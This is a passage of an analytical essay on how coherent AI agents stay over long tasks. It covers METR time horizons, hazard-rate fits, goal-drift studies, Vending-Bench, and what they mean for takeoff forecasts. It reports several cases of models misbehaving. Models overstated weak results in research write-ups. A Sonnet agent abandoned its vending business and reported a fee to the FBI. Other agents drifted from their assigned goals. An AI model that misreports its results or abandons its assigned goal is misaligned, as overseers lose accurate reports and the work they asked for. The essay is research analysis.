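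### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has measured something similar since March 2025. It pays skilled contractors to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent attempts each task, usually six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which this chance is 50%. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is always shorter.

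METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The contractors are also new to each task, so a two-hour task would take a freelancer two hours, but an employee who knew the project might need much less.

METR's typical task of several hours is like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. METR would not count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, since 1,000 people could do them at once. A model with a long time horizon therefore needs some ability to keep its work on a task coherent.

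Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's estimates as they stood in October 2026:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
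| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

The longer horizons are very uncertain. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to about 60 hours. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this is because the task set contained few very long tasks and METR had often guessed how long those take humans instead of measuring it. METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

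In January 2026, METR enlarged its earlier set of tasks, re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or 4.3 months (METR, 2026). In November, METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new tasks are still estimates.

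METR's results for GPT-5 (August 2025) suggest that a good deal of this is skill rather than persistence. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, six attempts at one task would all have ended the same way only about 3% of the time. GPT-5's horizon therefore seems to have depended mainly on which tasks it could do, although an agent could also fail a task every time because it lost its way at the same point on each attempt.

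### Constant and falling hazard rates

In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple explanation for why agents fail more often on longer tasks. He argued that METR's data roughly fit a constant hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. At a constant rate, an agent that has worked for nine hours without a mistake is as likely to fail in the tenth hour as it was in the first.

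Success then declines the way a radioactive material decays. With T as the 50% horizon and t as the length of the task,

P(success) = 0.5^(t/T).

An agent's chance of success halves with each horizon added to the task's length. An agent with a 10-hour horizon succeeds on 50% of 10-hour tasks, 25% of 20-hour tasks and 12.5% of 30-hour tasks. It succeeds on 80% of tasks that take about 3.2 hours and 99% of tasks that take about 9 minutes. Ord suggests this is because a long task consists of many smaller ones, and failing at any of them means failing the whole task.

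Gus Hamilton reanalysed the same data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how machines wear out. It adds one number, the shape k:

P(success) = 0.5^((t/T)^k).

When k is 1, this is Ord's formula. When k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the work goes on, so an agent that survives the early part becomes less likely to fail in each later hour. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for METR's human contractors. For an agent with a 10-hour horizon, these shapes give:

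| Length of task | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 5 hours | 71% | 63% | 58% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 100 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

The differences are small up to 20 hours and very large at 100. Of two agents with the same horizon, one may almost never finish a task ten times that long, while the other finishes it one time in five. The second agent is also worse at short tasks. Hamilton's curve and Ord's fit the available data about equally well, because few of the tasks were long enough to distinguish them. Ord has since said that Hamilton is probably right.

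METR's later estimates also point to a falling hazard rate. If the rate were constant, the 80% horizon would be 32% of the 50% horizon. For the six models above, it is 10% to 23%, which implies a k of roughly 0.5 to 0.8. But this is a weak check, because METR takes both horizons from a single fitted curve of a different kind.

People may get better at a long task as they work on it in a way that models don't. Someone two days into a project knows which approaches failed and where the difficulties are. A language model's weights do not change while it works, so it can keep track of such things only through its notes and the text in its context window. Ord noticed that human success fell more slowly with task length than it would at a constant failure rate, and suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes.

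A falling hazard rate can also come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent's hazard rate stays constant within each task, but its half-life is 1 hour on half of the tasks and 10 hours on the rest. Overall, it succeeds half the time at about 2.6 hours. Ord's formula would then give a success rate of 0.1% at 26 hours, but the actual rate would be 8%, nearly all of it from the easier tasks. Differences between people could flatten the human curve in the same way, since some of METR's contractors were presumably much better than others. So a k of 0.37 does not show that any one person's hazard rate falls as they work on a task.

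Hamilton found no sign that larger models have a lower k. If that holds, making models larger lengthens the horizon without changing how success declines beyond it. However, the estimates for individual models are noisy, and Hamilton interprets them cautiously.

### Disputes about the horizons

METR's measurements of humans are weaker than its measurements of AI models. METR averages only the successful human attempts, which leaves out people who worked for a long time and failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took these failures into account and found that the tasks were harder for people than METR had assumed, which raised the models' horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two contractors would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the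 analysis.

The horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve. METR (2026) calculated in March that capping task length at 8 hours would lower the 50% horizons by 10–15%, and that the 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% higher.

Another complaint is that a tenfold increase in human time does not always mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that it does. Tasks hardly became more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Perhaps a half-hour task often consists of more of the same kind of work as a three-minute one, so a model that can do one can do the other. Whatever the reason, a tenfold increase in horizon does not represent a fixed gain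 in persistence or any other ability.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the author and investor Ramez Naam compared the horizons with work inside AI companies, using figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their employees' use of AI. Faisal reports that the horizon on this work at 80% success was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam did not have METR measurements for these models and inferred them from a general index of AI capability, which may account for some of the gap. Some of the tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses.

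Real work is messier than METR's original tasks in ways that have little to do with length. The instructions are incomplete, the background is in somebody's head, and no program can check the result. When the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, none of them met the standard it expects of employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

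METR's November update also included tasks that need judgment. One asked models to design AI evaluations that METR could use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) reached "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

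An agent that designs a bad evaluation may still have worked at it single-mindedly, because taste is a skill that even a fully coherent agent can lack.

### Lack of skill, loss of memory and loss of purpose

An agent may fail a long task because it could not do some step, forgot something it needed, or stopped pursuing the goal. A success rate does not distinguish between these causes. The last is the most important for coherence but also the hardest to isolate.

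*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) tested models on a task that required nearly no skill, with no planning or outside knowledge. The models were given a dictionary that paired words with numbers. On each turn, they received some of the words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. Many models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn, but their accuracy fell as the turns went by.

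This is a serious problem because small error rates compound. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result, the number of steps at which it has an even chance of success is

ln 0.5 / ln p.

If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task without an error. At 99.9% per step, it has the same chance on a 693-step task. An improvement that looks trivial on a short test therefore lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

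The longer text explained part of the decline. To look for another cause, Sinha and colleagues edited the models' earlier answers to contain more or fewer mistakes, keeping the length the same. Models made more new mistakes when their earlier answers contained more. This seems to happen because a model trained to continue text in a consistent way also continues its own pattern of errors. Larger models were no less prone to this.

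Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided the effect, though Hägele and colleagues found that the errors of such models still become more scattered with longer reasoning. In a version of the task where the model did as many steps as it could in a single reply, GPT-5 (August 2025) completed over 1,000 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) completed 432. Some very large models without reasoning failed within a few steps.

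When errors cause more errors, the hazard rate rises during a task, whereas Hamilton found that it falls. The two results can be reconciled. In the adding task, the model gets no sign that its total is wrong, whereas in programming, failing tests give it a chance to fix its mistakes. METR also scores only the final result, so mistakes that the agent later corrects don't count. Finally, Hamilton's curve combines tasks of very different difficulty.

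*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-OSS-20B (August 2025) on grids. The model saw the whole grid before every step, so it had little to remember. The researchers chose this design partly because even leading models did badly when they could see only part of a grid, often retracing their steps. With the whole grid visible, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in all 100 runs where it had to make a detour to fetch a key and unlock a door on the way to the goal, and almost 99% of its moves were the best available.

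The model chose worse moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls. It was also less accurate when it was farther from the goal, but once the researchers accounted for grid size and walls, distance mattered only on the larger grids. These errors look more like trouble working out a route than a failure to keep pursuing the goal.

The model did seem less goal-directed when a grid contained something that resembled a goal. On some grids, two routes were equally short, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in about two thirds of runs, which did not make its route longer. It reached the goal slightly less often than on identical grids without a key (71% against 76%), but the difference is small enough to be chance.

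**Correcting for skill.** Everitt and colleagues tried to measure loss of purpose directly. They first tested each ability a task required on its own, then calculated how well the model would do if it used those abilities fully:

Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result with the model's own skills − random result).

Suppose a model has to stack the two tallest blocks, and its towers average 17 cm. Towers of two randomly picked blocks average 15 cm. When its only job is to estimate one block's height, the model makes some errors, and simulated towers built with errors of the same size average 17.5 cm. The model's towers are 2 cm taller than the random ones and the simulated towers are 2.5 cm taller, so the model's score is 2 / 2.5, or 0.8.

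Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with three to five blocks per task. Besides the tall tower, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes only naming the arrangement and sometimes building it. During building, one action in five went wrong at random, and one status message in five came with an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

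Most models fell short of the maximum score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash (both early 2025) came closest, and their small shortfall may have been due to chance. The most common failure looked like laziness. Every model took significantly fewer measurements of a block when measuring was the first step of a larger job than when it was the whole job. Telling the models to try harder helped only somewhat.

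This is good evidence that an agent can have a skill and not use it when a larger goal calls for it. But the tasks were short, and a run usually had to finish within about 100 steps. Everitt and colleagues left out the few runs that did not finish, some of which may have been the clearest cases of an agent losing its goal. They also did not give the tasks to people, although psychologists use similar ones, such as timing how long someone keeps trying to solve anagrams that may have no solution.

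In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues had models manage a simulated investment portfolio. The initial instructions gave the model one goal, and later events pushed it towards a competing one. In the harder versions, the model first spent a long stretch on a different goal, as instructed, and then had to return to its original one.

All four models drifted from their goals to some extent. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024), in a scaffold that helped it plan, did best, keeping almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the hardest setting. The models drifted more by leaving old investments in place than by making new ones that conflicted with the goal.

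The original instructions were still in the text the model was reading, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the drift. Arike and colleagues connect it to the models' tendency to continue whatever pattern the text contained, a tendency that grew as the text got longer. After fifty purchases for one purpose, a fifty-first for the same purpose is the natural continuation. People do this too. Someone who moves to a new department may keep filling in the old department's forms for weeks, but would stop at once if anybody asked why. The models in this study date from 2024, and newer ones may drift much less.

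### Running a business for months

The best-known test of persistence that includes a human participant is *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs. The agent runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices, and pays a fee of $2 a day. Each job is easy, but a run lasts up to 2,000 messages, long enough for the agent to forget an order or undo its own pricing. The agent can see only its recent history, but it has a notepad and a searchable database for everything else.

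Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) ended with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs, and o3-mini (January 2025) with $907. Both averages were higher than the $844 earned by one person, who had never seen the simulation and played for five hours.

Their worst runs are more informative. Sonnet's ended with $476 and o3-mini's with $369, both less than the starting money. Sonnet typically stopped making sales about four fifths of the way through a run, while the person kept the machine going to the end. Only one person attempted the task, so we can't tell how often people would fail, but it is hard to imagine many failing as Sonnet did in its worst run. Sonnet assumed an order had arrived when it was still on its way, found nothing to stock, decided the business had closed, and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a financial crime.

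That run began with a mistake about a delivery date. An employee who made the same mistake would check again the next morning. Sonnet instead came to believe a story based on the error, in which running the machine was no longer its job. Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between these breakdowns and when the agent's memory filled up, so they doubt that memory was the cause. The breakdowns are probably better described as failures to recover, which start with a small lack of skill and end with the agent no longer pursuing its goal at all.

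*Vending-Bench 2*, which Andon Labs released in November 2025, lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) turned $500 into an average of about $5,500, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) turned it into about $8,000. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could make around $63,000. These models mostly keep trading for the whole year, and they now fall short because they bargain and plan poorly, seldom because they lose track of the goal. *Vending-Bench 2* has no human score.

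### Paid projects

Simulations leave out customers who look at the result and decide whether to accept it. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), also led by Mazeika, uses 240 projects that freelancers completed for pay, including animations, architectural drawings and small games. The projects took the freelancers about 29 hours on average, though half took under 12. Reviewers compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and count how often a reasonable client would find it at least as good.

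Success rates on the projects have risen faster than most measures of long work. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of them. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, all 2026 models.

Reviewers found poor quality in about 46% of the early failed projects, missing or incomplete parts in 36%, damaged or unusable files in 18%, and inconsistencies in 15%, such as a house that looked different in each drawing. A project could have more than one of these problems. Poor quality is a lack of skill. The inconsistent house is closer to incoherence, since the second drawing undoes the work of the first, but the agent may also have been unable to draw the same house twice. An unfinished project could have any of the three causes.

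The index has no score for people. For each project, it uses one freelancer's accepted work as the standard, and it leaves out freelancers who missed the deadline or never replied. If a second professional did all 240 projects, reviewers would surely prefer the original some of the time. The human score to compare with 41.3% is therefore unknown, but below 100%.

### How often people do what they intend

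Psychologists have studied for decades whether people do what they intend to do, mostly by asking them about their intentions and checking later whether they followed through. In *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (2016), Paschal Sheeran and Thomas Webb conclude from reviews of this research that people act on their intentions about half the time. Much of the evidence concerns health behaviors, such as exercising, eating better or getting a medical test.

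When people's intentions strengthen, their behaviour changes less, on average, than their intentions do. Webb and Sheeran (2006) combined 47 experiments that had successfully changed what people intended to do. Intentions rose by an average of 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36.

This "half" isn't comparable to the 50% in a time horizon. METR chose 50% as the point at which to read its curve, and every agent that can do anything reaches it at some task length, whereas the share of intentions that people carry out is an empirical finding. That finding also covers tasks that need hardly any skill, such as going for a walk. People fail to do these mostly because they forget, put them off or do something else, so the figure measures lost purpose better than anything METR reports.

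The people in these studies were also following their own intentions, and nobody was paying them or waiting for the result. People keep to assigned work far better than to resolutions, partly because employers set deadlines and colleagues ask questions. An agent in a scaffold has only assigned work, so it looks better than it should when compared with someone's gym attendance, and worse than it should when compared with a salaried engineer who has a manager and a calendar.

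Sheeran and Webb divide the problem into getting started, keeping going and bringing the goal to a close. A language model has no trouble with the first, because it starts as soon as its instructions arrive. Suppose that of 100 people who intend to take up running, 30 never begin and 20 give up. Only half of the 100 follow through, but 50 of the 70 who began do, or 71%. The 71% is the figure to compare with a language model's, but the usual summary of the research leaves it out. Both people and language models can also carry on with a goal when they should have stopped or asked.

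Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) reviewed 94 tests of plans that name a moment and an action, such as "when I finish breakfast, I will put on my running shoes". People who made such plans reached their goals more often than people who had only the goal, by about 0.65 standard deviations. The plan hardly changes how much they want to run, but finishing breakfast reminds them to do it. Similarly, a developer can put a checklist in an agent's scaffold so that the model does not have to keep track of the whole project.

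## Why takeoff forecasts need a measure of coherence

A takeoff forecast usually starts from what AI agents can achieve now and how fast that has been improving. What an agent achieves depends on how much ability it has and also on how much of that ability goes to waste, and the two may change at different speeds. Sohl-Dickstein put this as a rough formula:

Effective capability = raw capability × share applied coherently

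Some of Sohl-Dickstein's critics define an agent's general competence in nearly the same way, as intelligence multiplied by coherence. They argue that because companies train for this product, the usual arguments about powerful AI still hold if "competence" replaces "intelligence". The product is enough to describe today's agents, but not to extrapolate a trend, because coherence is a fraction that can't exceed 1, while raw capability has no obvious limit.

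Suppose takeoff will begin once effective capability has grown 16-fold, and raw capability doubles every year. If the coherent share stays constant, this takes four doublings, or four years. Now suppose one advance in training lets agents apply all their ability coherently. If the share is 1/8 today, the advance multiplies effective capability by 8, leaving one doubling, or one year. If the share is 1/2 today, the advance only doubles effective capability, leaving three years.

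| Coherent share now | Raw capability now | Effective capability now | Years left if the share stays constant | Years left if the share rises to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 1/8 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 1/16 | 16 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Every agent in the table performs equally well today, so a forecaster could not tell which row applies by measuring present performance. The numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows the coherent share of any current model, and a real advance would probably raise it only part of the way.

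The formula also treats incoherent effort as merely useless, when it may do harm. If 60% of an agent's work helps and the other 40% undoes an equal amount of it, the net result is 20%. Raising the helpful share to 80% triples the net result to 60%. Small gains in consistency could therefore matter more than the formula implies.

Leaving coherence out can also make a forecast too fast. Suppose that over the past two years raw capability grew 4-fold and the coherent share rose from 1/4 to 1. Effective capability, the product of the two, grew 16-fold, and extending that trend gives another 16-fold rise in the next two years. But the share cannot rise above 1, so if raw capability keeps growing at the same rate, the next 16-fold rise will take four years.

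### What published models use instead

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, published a model of takeoff. It estimates how much computing power it would take to train an AI that could do all the mental work people are paid for. It then projects how soon companies could train one as they spend more and as chips and algorithms improve, with AI doing a growing part of the research. Davidson estimated that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of this work, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of it.

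Such a model accounts for coherence through its list of tasks. Suppose a project manager's job consists of 50 tasks, and an AI can do each of them. If the AI forgets on Thursday what it agreed to on Tuesday, the company still needs someone to keep the tasks consistent with one another. A forecaster could reasonably count this as a 51st task, but then much of the forecast depends on when AI will master it, and the model provides no separate way to estimate that.

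In the AI Futures Project's model, AI first automates coding, then "research taste" (skill at choosing which experiments to run), and then improves itself in a feedback loop. Neither this model nor Davidson's seems to have a separate term for coherence. The models probably omit it because nobody can measure it, so a term for it would only add a guess. Simplicity doesn't explain the omission in Davidson's model, which already has sixteen main parameters and about fifty others.

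*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) set out a much simpler version in August. It forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were that AI made coding twice as fast at the time, that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20, and that the speed-up minus 1 was doubling every five months. To get from 2 to 20, the speed-up minus 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a forecast of May 2028.

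All three numbers combine coherence with skill. An agent that abandons half its programs speeds up coding less, which lowers the first number. If agents later learn to finish what they start, the third number will change, and the model can't predict when.

In August, the full model could estimate when the automated coder would arrive from time horizons, coding speed-up or revenue. The three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. But all three extrapolate from past growth, so a sudden change in what drives that growth would make all three estimates wrong.

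In November METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI itself had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. In August Lifland's middle estimate for an automated coder had been January 2030. By November all the forecasters expected a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

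They reached these dates by several routes:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the software speed-up gained per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
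| Use a toy model by Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The last date moves later if the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

It isn't clear that a missing coherence term caused the surprise in November. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations, including wrong parameters and flaws in the model's structure, and reached no strong conclusion. Agents may have become steadier or cleverer, or METR's estimate may be too high. A single figure for the speed-up is consistent with all three explanations, though each implies a different future.

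### What extending the time-horizon trend assumes

The original AI Futures Model relied on METR's time horizon, the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time. By August its creators thought this method had huge weaknesses. They did not know what horizon an automated coder would need, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster had cut the required horizon from three years to one year.

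The choice between a one-year and a three-year horizon alone shifts the forecast by about six months. If the horizon is now one working week of 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, and a working year is 2,000 hours, reaching one year takes 5.6 doublings, or 20 months, and reaching three years takes 7.2 doublings, or 26 months. This assumes a constant doubling time, which is the more serious dispute.

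An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time. This could rise sharply, with hardly any change in the agent's skill at each step, if the agent got better at returning to its goal after a mistake. Imagine an agent that makes a serious mistake every two hours on average, and fails the task unless it notices and repairs the damage. If it repairs 90% of its mistakes, its horizon is about 14 hours. If it repairs 99%, its horizon is about 139 hours, although it makes mistakes as often as before. If it repairs all of them, its horizon has no limit.

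Such a change would be hard to recognise when it began. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers why Anthropic's results jumped after the release of Mythos. Anthropic may simply have caught up with its rivals. It may have used an unusual amount of computing power, which brings future progress forward but can't be repeated at the same rate. AI may have been learning general skills for acting as an agent, in which case the acceleration should continue. Or AI may already have been speeding up Anthropic's own researchers, which Todd doubted at the time. The jump alone didn't help distinguish between these explanations, but measuring how well the new model recovered from errors, compared with the old one, would have provided some evidence about the third.

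The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research reports that the horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check than on METR's tasks, and considers a gap of well over 100 times plausible. It had expected a gap of about 4 times. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, horizons on typical work inside AI companies are 2 or 3 times shorter than on METR's tasks, a much smaller shortfall than Naam estimated.

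A plausible reason for the gap is that failing tests prompt the agent to keep working, as a manager would, so it needs less persistence of its own. If so, a long horizon on such tasks is partly due to the tests. A forecast that assumes the same horizon for research without quick tests will then be too optimistic about that research, though it may be right about ordinary programming, which is a large part of AI development.

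Even a correct horizon isn't enough to predict how much faster research will go. *METR Time Horizons* extends the trend to horizons of about six months by early 2028, and suggests that this would probably speed up research inside AI companies about 2-fold. METR found a speed-up of roughly that size by October 2026, when the best released models had horizons nearer to a week. Companies' stronger unreleased models account for some of the difference. But people can also get a lot of work out of agents that lose track of a task after a week, as long as someone is there to correct them.

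### Thresholds and gradual change

Forecasters disagreed about the shape of takeoff long before any of these measurements existed. In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that AI would transform the world gradually by the standards of this debate. He reasoned that before anyone has incredibly powerful AI, someone will have very powerful AI, and it will already be changing the economy. As a test, he predicted that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

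Yudkowsky replied that smooth progress in a technology need not produce smooth effects. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, its structure was almost the same, but it produced hardly any power. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's design but far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano answered the second example by arguing that companies are trying to make AI useful, whereas evolution did not select apes for usefulness, and that qualities people work on directly tend to improve steadily. Yudkowsky thinks this argument assumes the steady improvement it was meant to establish.

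Coherence is a good candidate for a threshold. If a single uncorrected mistake ruins the result, a project of 1,000 steps has ten times as many places to fail as one of 100 steps.

| Chance of getting each step right | Success on 1,000 steps | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 37% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 90% | 99% |

The error rate falls by the same factor from each row to the next. For a customer who needs the whole project, the agent goes from never succeeding to usually succeeding within two of these steps. Yudkowsky's view would predict this pattern.

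But companies don't have to wait until the agent can complete 1,000 steps alone. They can divide the project into ten pieces of 100 steps, have someone check each piece, and repeat the ones that fail. At 99% reliability per step, a piece takes 2.7 attempts on average, so the project takes 27 attempts instead of 10. Companies can afford the extra attempts if the agent is cheap to run, and they need fewer as it becomes more reliable. As Christiano would expect, the agent's usefulness then rises gradually with its reliability instead of jumping at a threshold.

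Whether Christiano or Yudkowsky is right about coherence therefore depends partly on how much valuable work people can divide and check. Software fits Christiano's view because people can divide it into pieces and check each one. A research programme whose first result arrives after eight months fits Yudkowsky's, because nobody can tell after the first week whether that week's work was any good. The same agents could therefore change one industry gradually and another suddenly.

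A few people expect AI to stay incoherent until long after it has become superintelligent in other respects. On that view, AI would spend a long period able to solve very hard problems on request but unable to carry out a long plan of its own. This might be a comparatively safe time to use AI for AI safety research. But raw capability would keep growing while the coherent share of it stayed small, as in the lower rows of the first table. The longer this went on, the more capability a single advance in coherence could add to that share.

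### Agents that do research alone

Forecasts of takeoff depend above all on whether AI can do AI research without people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test of this built by Epoch AI. The agent has to invent a new training method and show that it works. The human standard is a recent published method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The tested models had never seen this method.

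GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the improvement from the human method, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, although both ran experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about whether models can invent such a method themselves.

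An agent could fail this test because it has no good ideas, or because it abandons a good idea after an unpromising first result. The score is the same in both cases. Epoch could learn more by giving the agents the central idea of the human method and asking them only to develop it. If they then came close to the human result, they had failed earlier for lack of ideas. If they still abandoned the idea, a lack of coherence would be the better explanation.

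The inflated write-ups are hard to classify for a similar reason. If an agent's goal was to find a better method, overstating a weak result works against that goal, because anyone who builds on the result will waste their time. But if training had rewarded the agent for results that sound impressive, it was pursuing such results quite consistently.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions whose answers nobody had published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. So the agents could finish a long technical job, which is a kind of coherence, without producing research that an expert would accept. Two questions are far too few to estimate a success rate, and models have improved since July. But the study suggests that finishing a project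 and finishing a worthwhile one are separate abilities, and a time horizon on programming tasks mostly measures the first.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. Any such agreement needs a measure of ability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n words that actually come next, then

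Perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and usually falls smoothly as models grow, which makes it attractive for forecasts and agreements.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on the idea, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model a much better agent without making it better at predicting text.

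Perplexity is especially uninformative about coherence. The test has the model predict each word from the true text so far, so its earlier mistakes don't affect its later predictions. An agent at work reads its own output, and a wrong assumption from the first hour is still there in the tenth. Two models could both have a perplexity of 8 even if one corrects its wrong assumption and the other builds on it for the rest of the week. A forecast that used perplexity to measure raw capability would still need a separate measure of the coherent share.

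### Measuring the speed-up directly

Forecasters can reasonably reply that they care about how much AI speeds up research, and that they can try to measure that directly. If agents waste half their effort, the speed-up will be smaller, and the measurement will reflect that without anyone having to define coherence. Critics of Sohl-Dickstein made the same point about power, arguing that an estimate of what an agent can do in the world presumably already accounts for the agent working against itself.

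The most ambitious attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal test results, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. They found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

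The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks and falling to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone would fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, so the case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that Anthropic has not released.

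A doubling of overall progress would mean a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in three steps:

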